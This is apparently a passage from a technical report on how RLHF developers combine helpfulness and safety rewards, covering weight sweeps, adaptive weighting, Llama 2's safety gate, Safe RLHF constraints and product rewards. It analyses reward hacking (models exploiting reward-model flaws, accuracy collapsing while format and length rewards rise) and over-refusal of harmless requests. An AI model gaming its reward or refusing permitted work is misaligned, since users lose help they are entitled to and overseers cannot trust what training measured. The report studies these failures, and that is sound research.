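Few developers can say in advance how many logits of helpfulness a logit of safety is worth, so they usually run a sweep. They train one model at each of several weightings, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on helpfulness with the remainder on safety. They measure each model's average helpfulness and safety on new prompts and plot the results. They can discard any model that another one beats on both measures. The remaining models form a trade-off curve, and the developer picks one of them. Wang and colleagues ran such a sweep as a baseline for their log-sigmoid rule, which a later section covers.

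If the developer evaluates the models from a sweep with the same reward models that trained them, a model that exploits a flaw in one of those scores will look like an improvement. Weights can also change how far a model moves from the starting model, and a model may look more balanced only because it has learned less. Recording the KL divergence for each run helps the developer spot this.

The number of weight combinations to try grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide a total weight of 1 between two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Liu and colleagues suggest using their mixing method to find promising KL strengths and then retraining only at those strengths. The same approach could narrow down which weights to try.

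Many teams simply set every weight to 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models to respond safely to harmful prompts, using GPT-4o as the grader. It gives four grades, which cover

- whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request;
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content;
- whether the reasoning and answer agree;
- whether the answer offers useful advice.

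The default reward is the unweighted sum of the four scores. The largest model in the project has 671 billion parameters and trained for 500 steps on 1,024 processors, so a full sweep of the weights at that scale would be infeasible.

The team tested setting some of the weights to zero. With all four grades, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.0 on a benchmark that checks the safety of both the reasoning and the answer. It scored 46.1 without the grade for harmful content, 47.9 without the grade for agreement, and 52.1 without the grade for safety assessment. Each of these three grades clearly matters, but the results don't show that 1 is the best weight for any of them.

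Sun and colleagues also compare their models with others on safety and on how often they refuse harmless prompts. The models in the rows below differ in training method rather than in score weights, but a developer would read the results of a sweep over weights the same way.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59.3 |
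| R1-Act | 49% | 78.8 |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR², trained with harmless prompts | 22% | 96.1 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², trained without harmless prompts | 48% | 99.0 |

Only SafeChain and the two SAVeR² models are on the trade-off curve, because each of the other models does worse on both measures than at least one of these three. Adding harmless prompts to SAVeR²'s training cut refusals by more than half but lowered safety by about three points. The team favours that version because it has the highest harmonic mean of safety and compliance, an average that drops sharply if either number is low. They therefore used different combining rules to train the model and to select it. A developer who expects to select models this way may want to consider whether the training reward should also drop sharply when either score is low.

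For the harmless prompts, Sun and colleagues used a different sum, which leaves out the grade for harmful content and rewards the model for answering. Giving each type of prompt its own fixed weights is a simple way to avoid assuming one exchange rate for all prompts. A gating network, covered later, instead learns to set the weights based on the prompt.

### Whether a weighted sum misses good compromises

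A common criticism of weighted sums is that no choice of weights will find certain balanced solutions. This is true or false depending on whether "solution" means a single response or a policy.

For single responses it is true. Response E, with margins of (0.8, 0.8), is efficient, meaning that no other available response is at least as good on both qualities and better on one. B is less safe and C is less helpful. Yet E never ranks first under any weights. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety, the rewards are

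- B: 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2
- C: −w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 4w
- E: 0.8w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8

As w increases, B's reward rises and C's falls. The two rewards are equal at w = 0.5, where both are 1, so for every w at least one of B and C has a reward of 1 or more, which is higher than E's. On the plot of helpfulness and safety, E lies below the straight line from B to C. Best-of-k selection with a weighted sum therefore never chooses E when B and C are also in the sample.

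Policies are different because they can randomise. A policy that gives B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has an average helpfulness margin of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1 and an average safety margin of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1. Both averages are higher than E's, so a policy that always gives E is not efficient.

In the same way, a developer who switches at random between any two policies can reach every pair of averages on the straight line joining their averages. The region of reachable averages is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents. Through any efficient point on the edge of a convex region, one can draw a straight line that keeps the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a set of weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

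This result comes from the wider study of reinforcement learning with several objectives. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain how random mixtures of policies that are each best for some weights can replace the other efficient policies. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) analyse convexity for policies that may randomise but follow the same rule at every step, and conclude that training on a weighted sum can reach any efficient pair of averages.

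At equal weights, B alone, C alone and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so the weights do not determine which of these policies training will produce. The KL penalty breaks such ties, because the exact solution is unique whenever γ is above zero. It also leaves some probability on E, but less as the penalty weakens and the policy shifts toward the lopsided responses. In the three-response example, the ideal policy gives E 29% of the time with γ = 1, but only 6% of the time with γ = 0.1.

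Whether that matters depends on what the developer cares about. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish between applying a rule to each outcome and then averaging, and averaging the outcomes first and then applying the rule. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference. For other rules it can reverse the ranking, as the minimum shows:

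| Policy | Average margins | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always E | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B 40% of the time, C 60% | (1, 1) | 1 | −1.4 |

The mixed policy has slightly better average scores than E, but its individual responses are much worse, because each one is either unsafe or unhelpful compared with the reference. Judges would prefer E to the reference 69% of the time on both helpfulness and safety. They would prefer the mixed policy to the reference only 55% of the time on helpfulness and 62% on safety.

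A person who asks a chatbot a question gets one response rather than an average, so for most safety purposes it is right to judge each response separately. The convexity result is correct, but it does not make the weighted sum adequate for a developer who wants every response to be acceptable. A trade-off curve is not enough for this developer, because it plots averages and would show the mixed policy as a good compromise. Counting the responses that fall below an acceptable level of safety would reveal the problem.

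### When the total rises and accuracy falls

The convexity result also assumes that training finds the best policy for the chosen weights. This assumption failed badly in the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 problems, sampling eight responses to each. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to 0 at the limit of 3,000.

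With equal weights, the sum of the format and length rewards rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a maximum of 2, during the five steps in which accuracy collapsed.

Training is hard to recover once short, well-formatted wrong answers are common, because GRPO learns about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses. If every problem were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would have no correct response at the accuracy before the collapse (0.258), compared with 47% at the accuracy after it (0.090).

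Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained models on three sets of competition-style problems. Besides equal weights, they tried fixed 2:1:1 weights favouring accuracy, their own adaptive weights, and an existing method that gives more weight to whichever rewards have recently improved most. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

| Weights in training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
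|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed, 1:1:1 | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed, 2:1:1 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| More weight on recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Adaptive | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Fixed equal weights made the model less accurate than it was before training, while adaptive weights made it more accurate. But fixed weights scored higher on the equal average of the three criteria, 75.35 to 66.75, and that average is what training with equal weights aims to maximise. A developer would prefer the adaptive model only if accuracy should receive more than about 51% of the total weight. For a mathematics model it surely should, since a neatly formatted wrong answer is useless, but that is a reason to choose different weights.

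The problem is therefore more likely to be the weights than the linear form. Equal weights correctly rank a correct, well-formatted response of acceptable length, which scores 3, above a wrong one that meets the other two criteria, which scores 2. But they can discourage long solutions that the model might not finish. Suppose a quick guess is right 10% of the time and always meets the other two criteria, for an expected reward of 2.1. A long solution is right 80% of the time if the model finishes it, for an expected reward of 2.8, and earns nothing if it runs out of tokens. With equal weights, the long solution has the higher expected reward only if the model finishes it more than 75% of the time. Doubling the weight on correctness lowers the threshold to 61%.

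Bad weights cannot be the whole explanation, though. The model trained with weights of 2:1:1 beat the one trained with equal weights on all three criteria, and so on their equal-weighted average. That should not have happened if equal-weight training had found the best policy for its own reward, at least on problems like those in training. Changing the algorithm also helped. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 54.34 under PPO, an older training algorithm, and 52.54 under GDPO. It seems that either GRPO training got stuck or this run was unlucky. The main results come from single runs, so it is hard to tell which.

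The failure was also less severe on another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, where equal weights raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87 and adaptive weights raised it to 18.60. Adaptive weights did much better than equal weights in a test of answering questions with citations. Their average of correctness and citation quality was 59.13 versus 51.03 for Qwen3-4B, and 75.56 versus 59.21 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The test most relevant to this report used ArmoRM's learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Adaptive weights improved the average by only about half a point on either model. ArmoRM also did the final scoring. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the strong correlation between the three scores. They leave safety training and strongly conflicting rewards to future work.

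### Weights that change during training

The adaptive method, AMRP, recalculates the weights from recent batches of responses. For each reward i, it keeps a running mean μ_i, a running standard deviation σ_i, and the latest change in the running mean, Δ_i. From these it calculates three factors:

- Shortfall: S_i = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μ_i)), where μ̄ is the average of the running means
- Volatility: V_i = 1 + λσ_i/(μ_i + ε)
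- Progress: P_i = softplus(−k_pΔ_i)

The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth ramp that stays near zero for very negative z and approaches z for large positive z. The constants k_s, k_p and λ control how strongly each factor responds, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The new weight is

w_i = K · S_iV_iP_i / (S₁V₁P₁ + … + S_KV_KP_K).

A reward gets more weight if its mean is below the others', if it varies a lot relative to its mean, or if it has stopped improving. The weights always average 1.

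Suppose all three rewards are pass-or-fail and their averages are steady at 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for both format and length. With the settings used in the mathematics test (k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of about 2.6 and the other two get about 0.2 each, a ratio of 13:1. In the guessing example above, these weights would make the long solution worth attempting even if the model finished it only 27% of the time.

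Yuan and colleagues may have tested too narrow a range of fixed weights to show that the improvement comes from adjusting the weights during training rather than from a constant preference for accuracy. Fixed weights of 2:1:1 reached an accuracy of only 45.92, but the adaptive weights may spend much of training at ratios like 13:1. If so, the fair comparison is with fixed weights of 5:1:1 or 10:1:1, and the published comparison stops at 2:1:1. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72 across the 12 settings of the method's constants that the team tried, and the headline result is the highest. Even the lowest is well above the 37.53 for equal weights.

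AMRP also needs scores on a common scale with a meaningful zero, because it compares their means. The arbitrary offsets of Bradley-Terry scores would change the weights, and negative means would distort the volatility factor, which divides by the mean. A developer with Bradley-Terry scores could convert each margin to a probability with the sigmoid before calculating the weights. Even then, a reward that can never rise very high, perhaps because its reward model scores every response low, would keep receiving weight that does no good.

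SPARD, proposed by Zhi and colleagues, shifts weight towards rewards that are improving, to concentrate training on what the model can currently learn, whereas AMRP shifts weight towards rewards that have stalled. SPARD measures each reward's reliable gain Q_i, which is the latest change in μ_i − βσ_i, where β sets the penalty for variability. It then multiplies the old weight by exp(ηQ_i), where η controls the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. At the team's setting of η = 3, a reliable gain of 0.05 raises a reward's weight by about 16% relative to a reward that is not improving.

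In the mathematics run that went wrong, format and length were improving while accuracy fell, so SPARD's rule would probably have moved weight away from accuracy when accuracy needed more. Yuan and colleagues did not test SPARD, but the older method in their comparison also favours recent improvement, and it reached an accuracy of 51.15, well above equal weights. Two nearly opposite rules both beat equal weights, most likely because equal weights were a poor baseline, so the results are weak evidence for either theory of which rewards deserve more weight.

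Compared with equal weights, SPARD raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 50.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.2 to 63.7 for Qwen3-8B. Part of that gain comes from a separate component that changes how much each type of prompt counts in training. When Zhi and colleagues removed the adaptive reward weights and kept that component, scores on five benchmarks fell by an average of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B.

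Both methods still add up the scores at every step. Zhi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a linear sum may not capture how conflicting objectives interact. The weights are the same for every response in a batch but different a hundred steps later, so the developer can no longer say what trade-off the finished model was trained to make. If safety scores are high early in training, AMRP will reduce the weight on safety, and a small gain in helpfulness can then make up for a large loss of safety.

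## Safety thresholds, constraints and products

With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any lack of safety. To prevent this, a developer can ignore the helpfulness score whenever the safety score falls below a threshold, or set a limit on average harm and adjust the safety weight during training to keep the model within it. A developer can also multiply the scores, so that a low safety score shrinks the reward for helpfulness.

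### Llama 2's safety gate

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with a safety gate, a rule that switches which score counts when the safety score crosses a fixed threshold. The models are now old, but Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, published the rule in enough detail to work through it. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and expressed each score as a number between 0 and 1. They also tagged the training prompts that seemed likely to draw out unsafe responses. The reward for a response then depends on these steps:

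1. If the prompt has a tag, use the safety score.
2. If it has no tag but the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
3. Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.
4. Convert the chosen score to a logit and whiten the result.

The table applies the first three steps and the logit to the four responses from the earlier example, using each response's chance of beating the reference as its score.

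| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reward, tagged prompt | Reward, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.12 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.95 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.27 | −1 | 3 |

When a prompt is tagged or a response falls below the safety threshold, no gain in helpfulness can make up for even a small loss of safety. On untagged prompts, extra safety above the threshold does not raise the reward, so any gain in helpfulness, however small, would offset a fall in safety from 0.99 to 0.15. D therefore gets the highest reward on an untagged prompt, even though judges would prefer the reference on safety 73% of the time.

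Safer responses probably still received higher rewards above the threshold, because part of the helpfulness model's training data came from Meta's safety comparisons. The helpfulness model's scores matched the human choice 62.8% of the time on the safety test set, only slightly less often than the safety model's 64.5%.

The gate does not guarantee that a safe response beats an unsafe one. B's reward is −2, but a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets −2.20. The rule compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score, which makes sense only if a given number means the same thing on both scales. Touvron and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings on a seven-point scale and found that they matched well overall, but the scores could still be too high or too low on particular prompts.

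### How many unsafe responses get through

Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 because it gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on the safety test set. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that fall below the threshold, so the gate catches 55 of every 100 unsafe responses and misses 45. Precision is the share of caught responses that are unsafe, so for every 55 unsafe responses the gate catches, it also catches about 7 safe ones.

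How bad 7 mistakes are depends on how many safe responses there were. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and exactly one was unsafe in 18%, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, it would have about 127 safe responses for every 100 unsafe ones, and the gate would wrongly catch about 5% of the safe ones.

Unsafe responses are much rarer on ordinary prompts. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 responses are unsafe. With the same error rates, the gate would flag 55 of the 100 unsafe responses and about 530 of the 9,900 safe ones, so its precision would drop to 9%. The real figure is probably better, since a safe response about cooking should be easier to recognise than a safe response about poisons. But the published precision comes from the sort of prompts that Meta tagged, while the threshold only makes a difference on untagged prompts,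 where nobody outside Meta knows the error rates.

Newer safety classifiers miss far fewer unsafe responses. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on their own dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and compared it with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Unsafe responses missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's gate | 0.89 | 0.55 | 45 |
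| Llama Guard | 0.90 | 0.59 | 41 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF classifier | 0.91 | 0.94 | 6 |

The first row uses a different test set from the other three, and the last classifier had an advantage because its test came from the same project as its training data. Still, a developer who builds a gate today can expect far fewer than 45 misses.

### The jump at the threshold

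A gate also makes the reward jump at the threshold. For example, a response to an untagged prompt might have a helpfulness score of 0.10. If its safety score is 0.14, the rule uses the safety score, and the reward before whitening is logit(0.14) = −1.82. If the safety score rises to 0.16, the rule uses the helpfulness score instead, so the reward drops to logit(0.10) = −2.20 even though the response is safer.

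This happens whenever the helpfulness score is below 0.15. When the helpfulness score is higher, the reward rises as safety improves, as it should, but the jump can be very large. With a helpfulness score of 0.90, the same small improvement in safety raises the reward from −1.82 to 2.20, a gain of about 4 logits. A difference of 0.02 in the safety score could easily be noise, so the reward for helpful responses near the threshold depends heavily on chance.

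One fix is to blend the two scores over a range of safety scores instead of switching between them at a single threshold. For example, the weight could shift steadily from safety to helpfulness as the safety score rises from 0.10 to 0.20. This removes the jump, but the reward can still fall as safety improves. For the response with a helpfulness score of 0.10, the blended reward falls from −1.97 to −1.98 as the safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16.

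A developer could instead subtract a constant, say 4, from the reward of every response that fails the gate. The same response's reward then rises from −5.82 to −2.20 as it crosses the threshold, instead of falling. However, this makes the jump at the threshold larger, and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90 now gains 8 logits there instead of 4. Taking the lower of the two scores, which the next section covers, avoids both the jump and the fall in reward when a response becomes safer.

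### Disagreement and over-refusal

The choice of rule matters most when the two reward models disagree, as when a response scores high on helpfulness and low on safety, or the reverse. Nathan Lambert pointed to these cases in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, days after the release. He admired the idea but thought that Meta's way of combining the models "clearly needs a bit of work".

He also described users' complaints that the chat models refused innocent requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a computer program). He noted that the models refused up to 27% of borderline requests in Meta's own tests. According to Lambert, most popular explanations attributed the refusals to too much reinforcement learning against imperfect reward models. Reward models of the time agreed with human choices only 65–75% of the time, so a model trained against them for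 too long picks up their quirks.

The gate may well have contributed. On a tagged prompt, only safety counts, so a polite refusal earns as much as a useful answer with the same safety score, and more than one with a slightly lower score. Some tagged prompts almost certainly have harmless answers, but the rule never rewards the model for finding them. On untagged prompts, a safe answer that the safety model mistakenly scores below 0.15 gets a low reward however useful it is. Longer training would make both effects worse, so this explanation is compatible with Lambert's.

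One fix is to let helpfulness count on tagged prompts once the safety score passes a stricter threshold, such as 0.8. Another is to set the threshold relative to the safety score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes any offset in the score. Neither helps if the safety model misjudges a response, which calls for better safety data on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### A limit on average harm

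A developer can set a limit on average harm instead of testing each response, and let training adjust the weight on safety until the model meets the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They used separate comparisons to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C that gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

A limit needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. So annotators also labelled each response as harmful or harmless, and the team added these labels to the cost model's loss. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₀, the loss is

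−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₀)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₀C(y₀)),

where s₁ and s₀ are +1 for harmful responses and −1 for harmless ones. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. The cost is then a margin over an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

A model trained only on the first round's comparisons predicted the safety label correctly 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and no cut-off on its scores separated safe responses from unsafe ones. Training on the safety labels as well raised accuracy to 95.6%. Accuracy fell to about 85% in the two later rounds, when the team added prompts that had fooled earlier models. When Ji and colleagues later had people grade the safety of responses, a cost of zero fell at the boundary between the safe and unsafe grades.

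Dai and colleagues would have liked to require C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ c_max.

They set c_max to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. At each step, the model trains on the reward

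(R − λC)/(1 + λ),

alongside a KL penalty of constant strength. After each step, the algorithm compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ_new = λ · exp(αλ(average C − c_max)),

where α sets the speed. If the model is too harmful, λ rises, and harm becomes more expensive. If the model is within the limit, λ falls, and helpfulness counts for more.

In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. An average cost of −1 would be 2 above the limit of −3, so λ would rise to exp(0.08), about 1.08. With an average cost of −5, it would fall to about 0.92. Because λ also appears inside the exponential, it grows slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.1, the same excess of 2 raises it by only 0.8% per step instead of 8%.

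At any moment, this is a weighted sum in which one unit of cost offsets λ units of helpfulness. If λ settles at a positive value, the average cost must equal the limit, because otherwise the update would keep changing λ. The trained model is then the best policy for a weighted sum with that fixed λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explicitly writes the objective as a weighted sum with the multipliers as weights.

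The three responses used earlier to test weighted sums illustrate this. B has margins of (4, −2) on helpfulness and safety, C has (−1, 3) and E has (0.8, 0.8). The starting model produces them equally often, and γ = 1. Suppose the developer wants an average safety margin of at least 1, and training maximises helpfulness plus λ times safety.

| λ | B | C | E | Average safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
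| 0 | 95% | 1% | 4% | −1.86 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 1.09 | 29% | 46% | 25% | 1 |

The multiplier rises from 0 and stops at about 1.09, where the model meets the requirement exactly. Setting the weight on safety to 1.09 times the weight on helpfulness, with the same KL penalty, would have produced the same model. But an acceptable average safety score is easier to choose than a weight, and with a constraint the weight adjusts when the prompts or reward models change. The model still gives the unsafe response B 29% of the time, because the very safe response C raises the average enough to meet the requirement.

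Even a strict limit on the average cost can allow harmful responses. If 90 responses out of 100 have a cost of −4 and the other 10 have a cost of 6, the average is −3. That satisfies the strictest limit that Dai and colleagues used, even though one response in ten is clearly harmful.

### How well Safe RLHF worked

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Crowdworkers judged its responses harmful on 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, many of which were designed to provoke harm. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons by human judges, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

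Much of this improvement may have come from the data, since each round brought new human labels and the last two added new attacks. To isolate the effect of the adjustable weight, the team also trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest and three highest values each improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced models, but these still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

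This result is surprising because, in theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the multiplier. The best weight may have been one the team didn't try, such as 1.5. The KL penalty may also have been weaker in the runs with fixed weights. Safe RLHF divides the reward by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed weights has no such division. If the team used it as written, a weight of 100 made the combined reward about a hundred times larger and the KL penalty correspondingly weaker. Changing the weight during training may also have helped the model avoid getting stuck. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence that an adjustable weight beats a well-chosen fixed one.

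Ji and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Dai's, repeated the method on three Alpaca models built on successive Llama models. They compared it with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, ordinary RLHF | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Harmlessness, ordinary RLHF | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
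| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF did better on both qualities for every model, though its lead on harmlessness was tiny for Alpaca 1. The comparison supports using separate labels and a constraint rather than a single label. It didn't include a fixed weighted sum of the separate scores, so it doesn't settle the question the first experiment left open.

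The method also has drawbacks. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes a rival method, calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard RLHF because the model and the multiplier change at the same time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the theory behind the Lagrangian method guarantees safety only for an average over the successive models produced in training, whereas a developer releases just one of them. It proposes a fixed penalty on max(average C − c_max, 0), which is zero when the model is within the limit. This removes the multiplier but still limits only the average cost.

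To limit the number of harmful responses, a developer could replace the cost C with a score of 1 for any response with C above 0 and 0 for any other. The average score is then the share of harmful responses, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most 1%. The training reward becomes R minus a fixed penalty for each harmful response. This brings back the jump in reward that a safety gate creates, and it treats mild and severe violations the same. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists two other successors to Safe RLHF: HC-RLHF, which requires the model to be safe with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

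### Thresholds where a score stops being reliable

The thresholds so far are minimum safety scores. A threshold can also be a maximum, above which a developer no longer trusts the score. Every reward model only approximates human judgement, and if training pushes its score high enough, the quality of the responses starts to fall. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls the score at which this happens the proxy point and uses it to set the threshold.

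They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. To find each proxy point, they trained the model on one reward alone with no KL penalty and tracked a separate measure of quality, which rose at first and then fell in both cases.

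The two rewards also interacted. The team fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and its peak was not at the proxy points found for each score separately. A developer who finds each score's ceiling separately may therefore set both ceilings at the wrong values.

Once the thresholds are known, training can use them in several ways:

- stay as close as possible to the starting model while each reward reaches at least its threshold;
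- stay as close as possible to the starting model while each reward lands exactly on its threshold;
- maximise the weighted sum while keeping every reward at or below its threshold.

Each version uses Lagrange multipliers, so the weights again change during training. In the first version, the multiplier on a score can fall to zero once the score is high enough, but the score may keep rising as a side effect of training on the others. The second version prevents this by allowing negative multipliers, so that increases in a score are rewarded below its threshold and penalised above it.

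Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constraints improved the final evaluation. They measured quality with an average of automatic text statistics rather than human ratings, so the result shows that the method can work when the developer has a trustworthy measure for finding the thresholds. Human ratings would cost much more. To reduce that cost, the team also developed a version that searches for the thresholds during a single training run.

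The original method used a tanh function to keep its multipliers between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a reward model based on a language model and found that tanh made the multipliers respond too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met its targets. They responded faster when clipped at −1 and 1.

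### Multiplying the scores

If helpfulness h and safety s both lie between 0 and 1, their product

u = h · s

works like a gate that closes gradually. A perfectly safe response keeps its full helpfulness score, a borderline one keeps half, and a dangerous one gets nothing.

When the reward is the product of helpfulness h and safety s, a small gain in helpfulness offsets a loss in safety s/h times as large. This ratio depends on the response, unlike in a weighted sum.

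| Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

When the scores are multiplied, a given gain in helpfulness makes up for a smaller loss of safety if the response is less safe to begin with. But the last row shows the risk that, for a safe response that is almost useless, such as a curt refusal, a small gain in helpfulness can make up for a large loss of safety. Doubling helpfulness always makes up for halving safety, so a rise in helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.2 offsets a drop in safety from 1 to 0.5.

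The product is also symmetric in the two scores. A helpful but unsafe response with scores of (0.9, 0.2) gets 0.18, the same as a safe but unhelpful one with (0.2, 0.9). A developer who cares more about safety can raise the safety score to a power, as in h · s³. Doubling helpfulness then offsets a fall in safety of only 21%, instead of 50% with the plain product.

Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0 whenever any one of them is 0, so the reward can't distinguish between responses that have a zero score. If every response in a GRPO group has a safety score of 0, every reward is 0, and the model learns nothing about which response was least harmful. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 also gets a reward of 0, the same as instructions for making a bomb. The graders therefore have to give some credit to a good refusal.

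Raw Bradley-Terry scores should never be multiplied together, because they can be negative. A response with margins of (−3, −3) would get a reward of 9, while one with margins of (2, 2) would get only 4. When the helpfulness score is negative, making a response safer lowers its reward. Converting each margin to a probability with the sigmoid before multiplying solves this. In the earlier example, the balanced response, A, then gets 0.53, compared with 0.26 for both C and D and 0.12 for B. The logarithm of this product is the log-sigmoid sum, which ranks responses the same way but trains the model differently.

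### Safe-completions at OpenAI

OpenAI used a product of this kind to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) say the earlier approach taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full details for igniting a firework compound when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused a differently worded question asking for the same information. The new approach instead grades the response.

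During reinforcement learning, one grader scores safety from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor or borderline violations in between. Another grader scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores. A response gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A well-explained refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.6 therefore earns a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.

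The team compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and the same training except for the approach to safety. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways.

In the controlled comparison, the new approach was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses averaged more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

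GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is consistent with training on a reward that gives partial credit for milder violations, whereas a gate treats everything above its threshold alike.

The full-point gain in helpfulness seems less impressive given how the team measured it. The scale gives a flat refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2, so replacing flat refusals with safety advice raises the average even if the user gets no closer to their goal. The human evaluation is more convincing because reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy.

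| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that reviewers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

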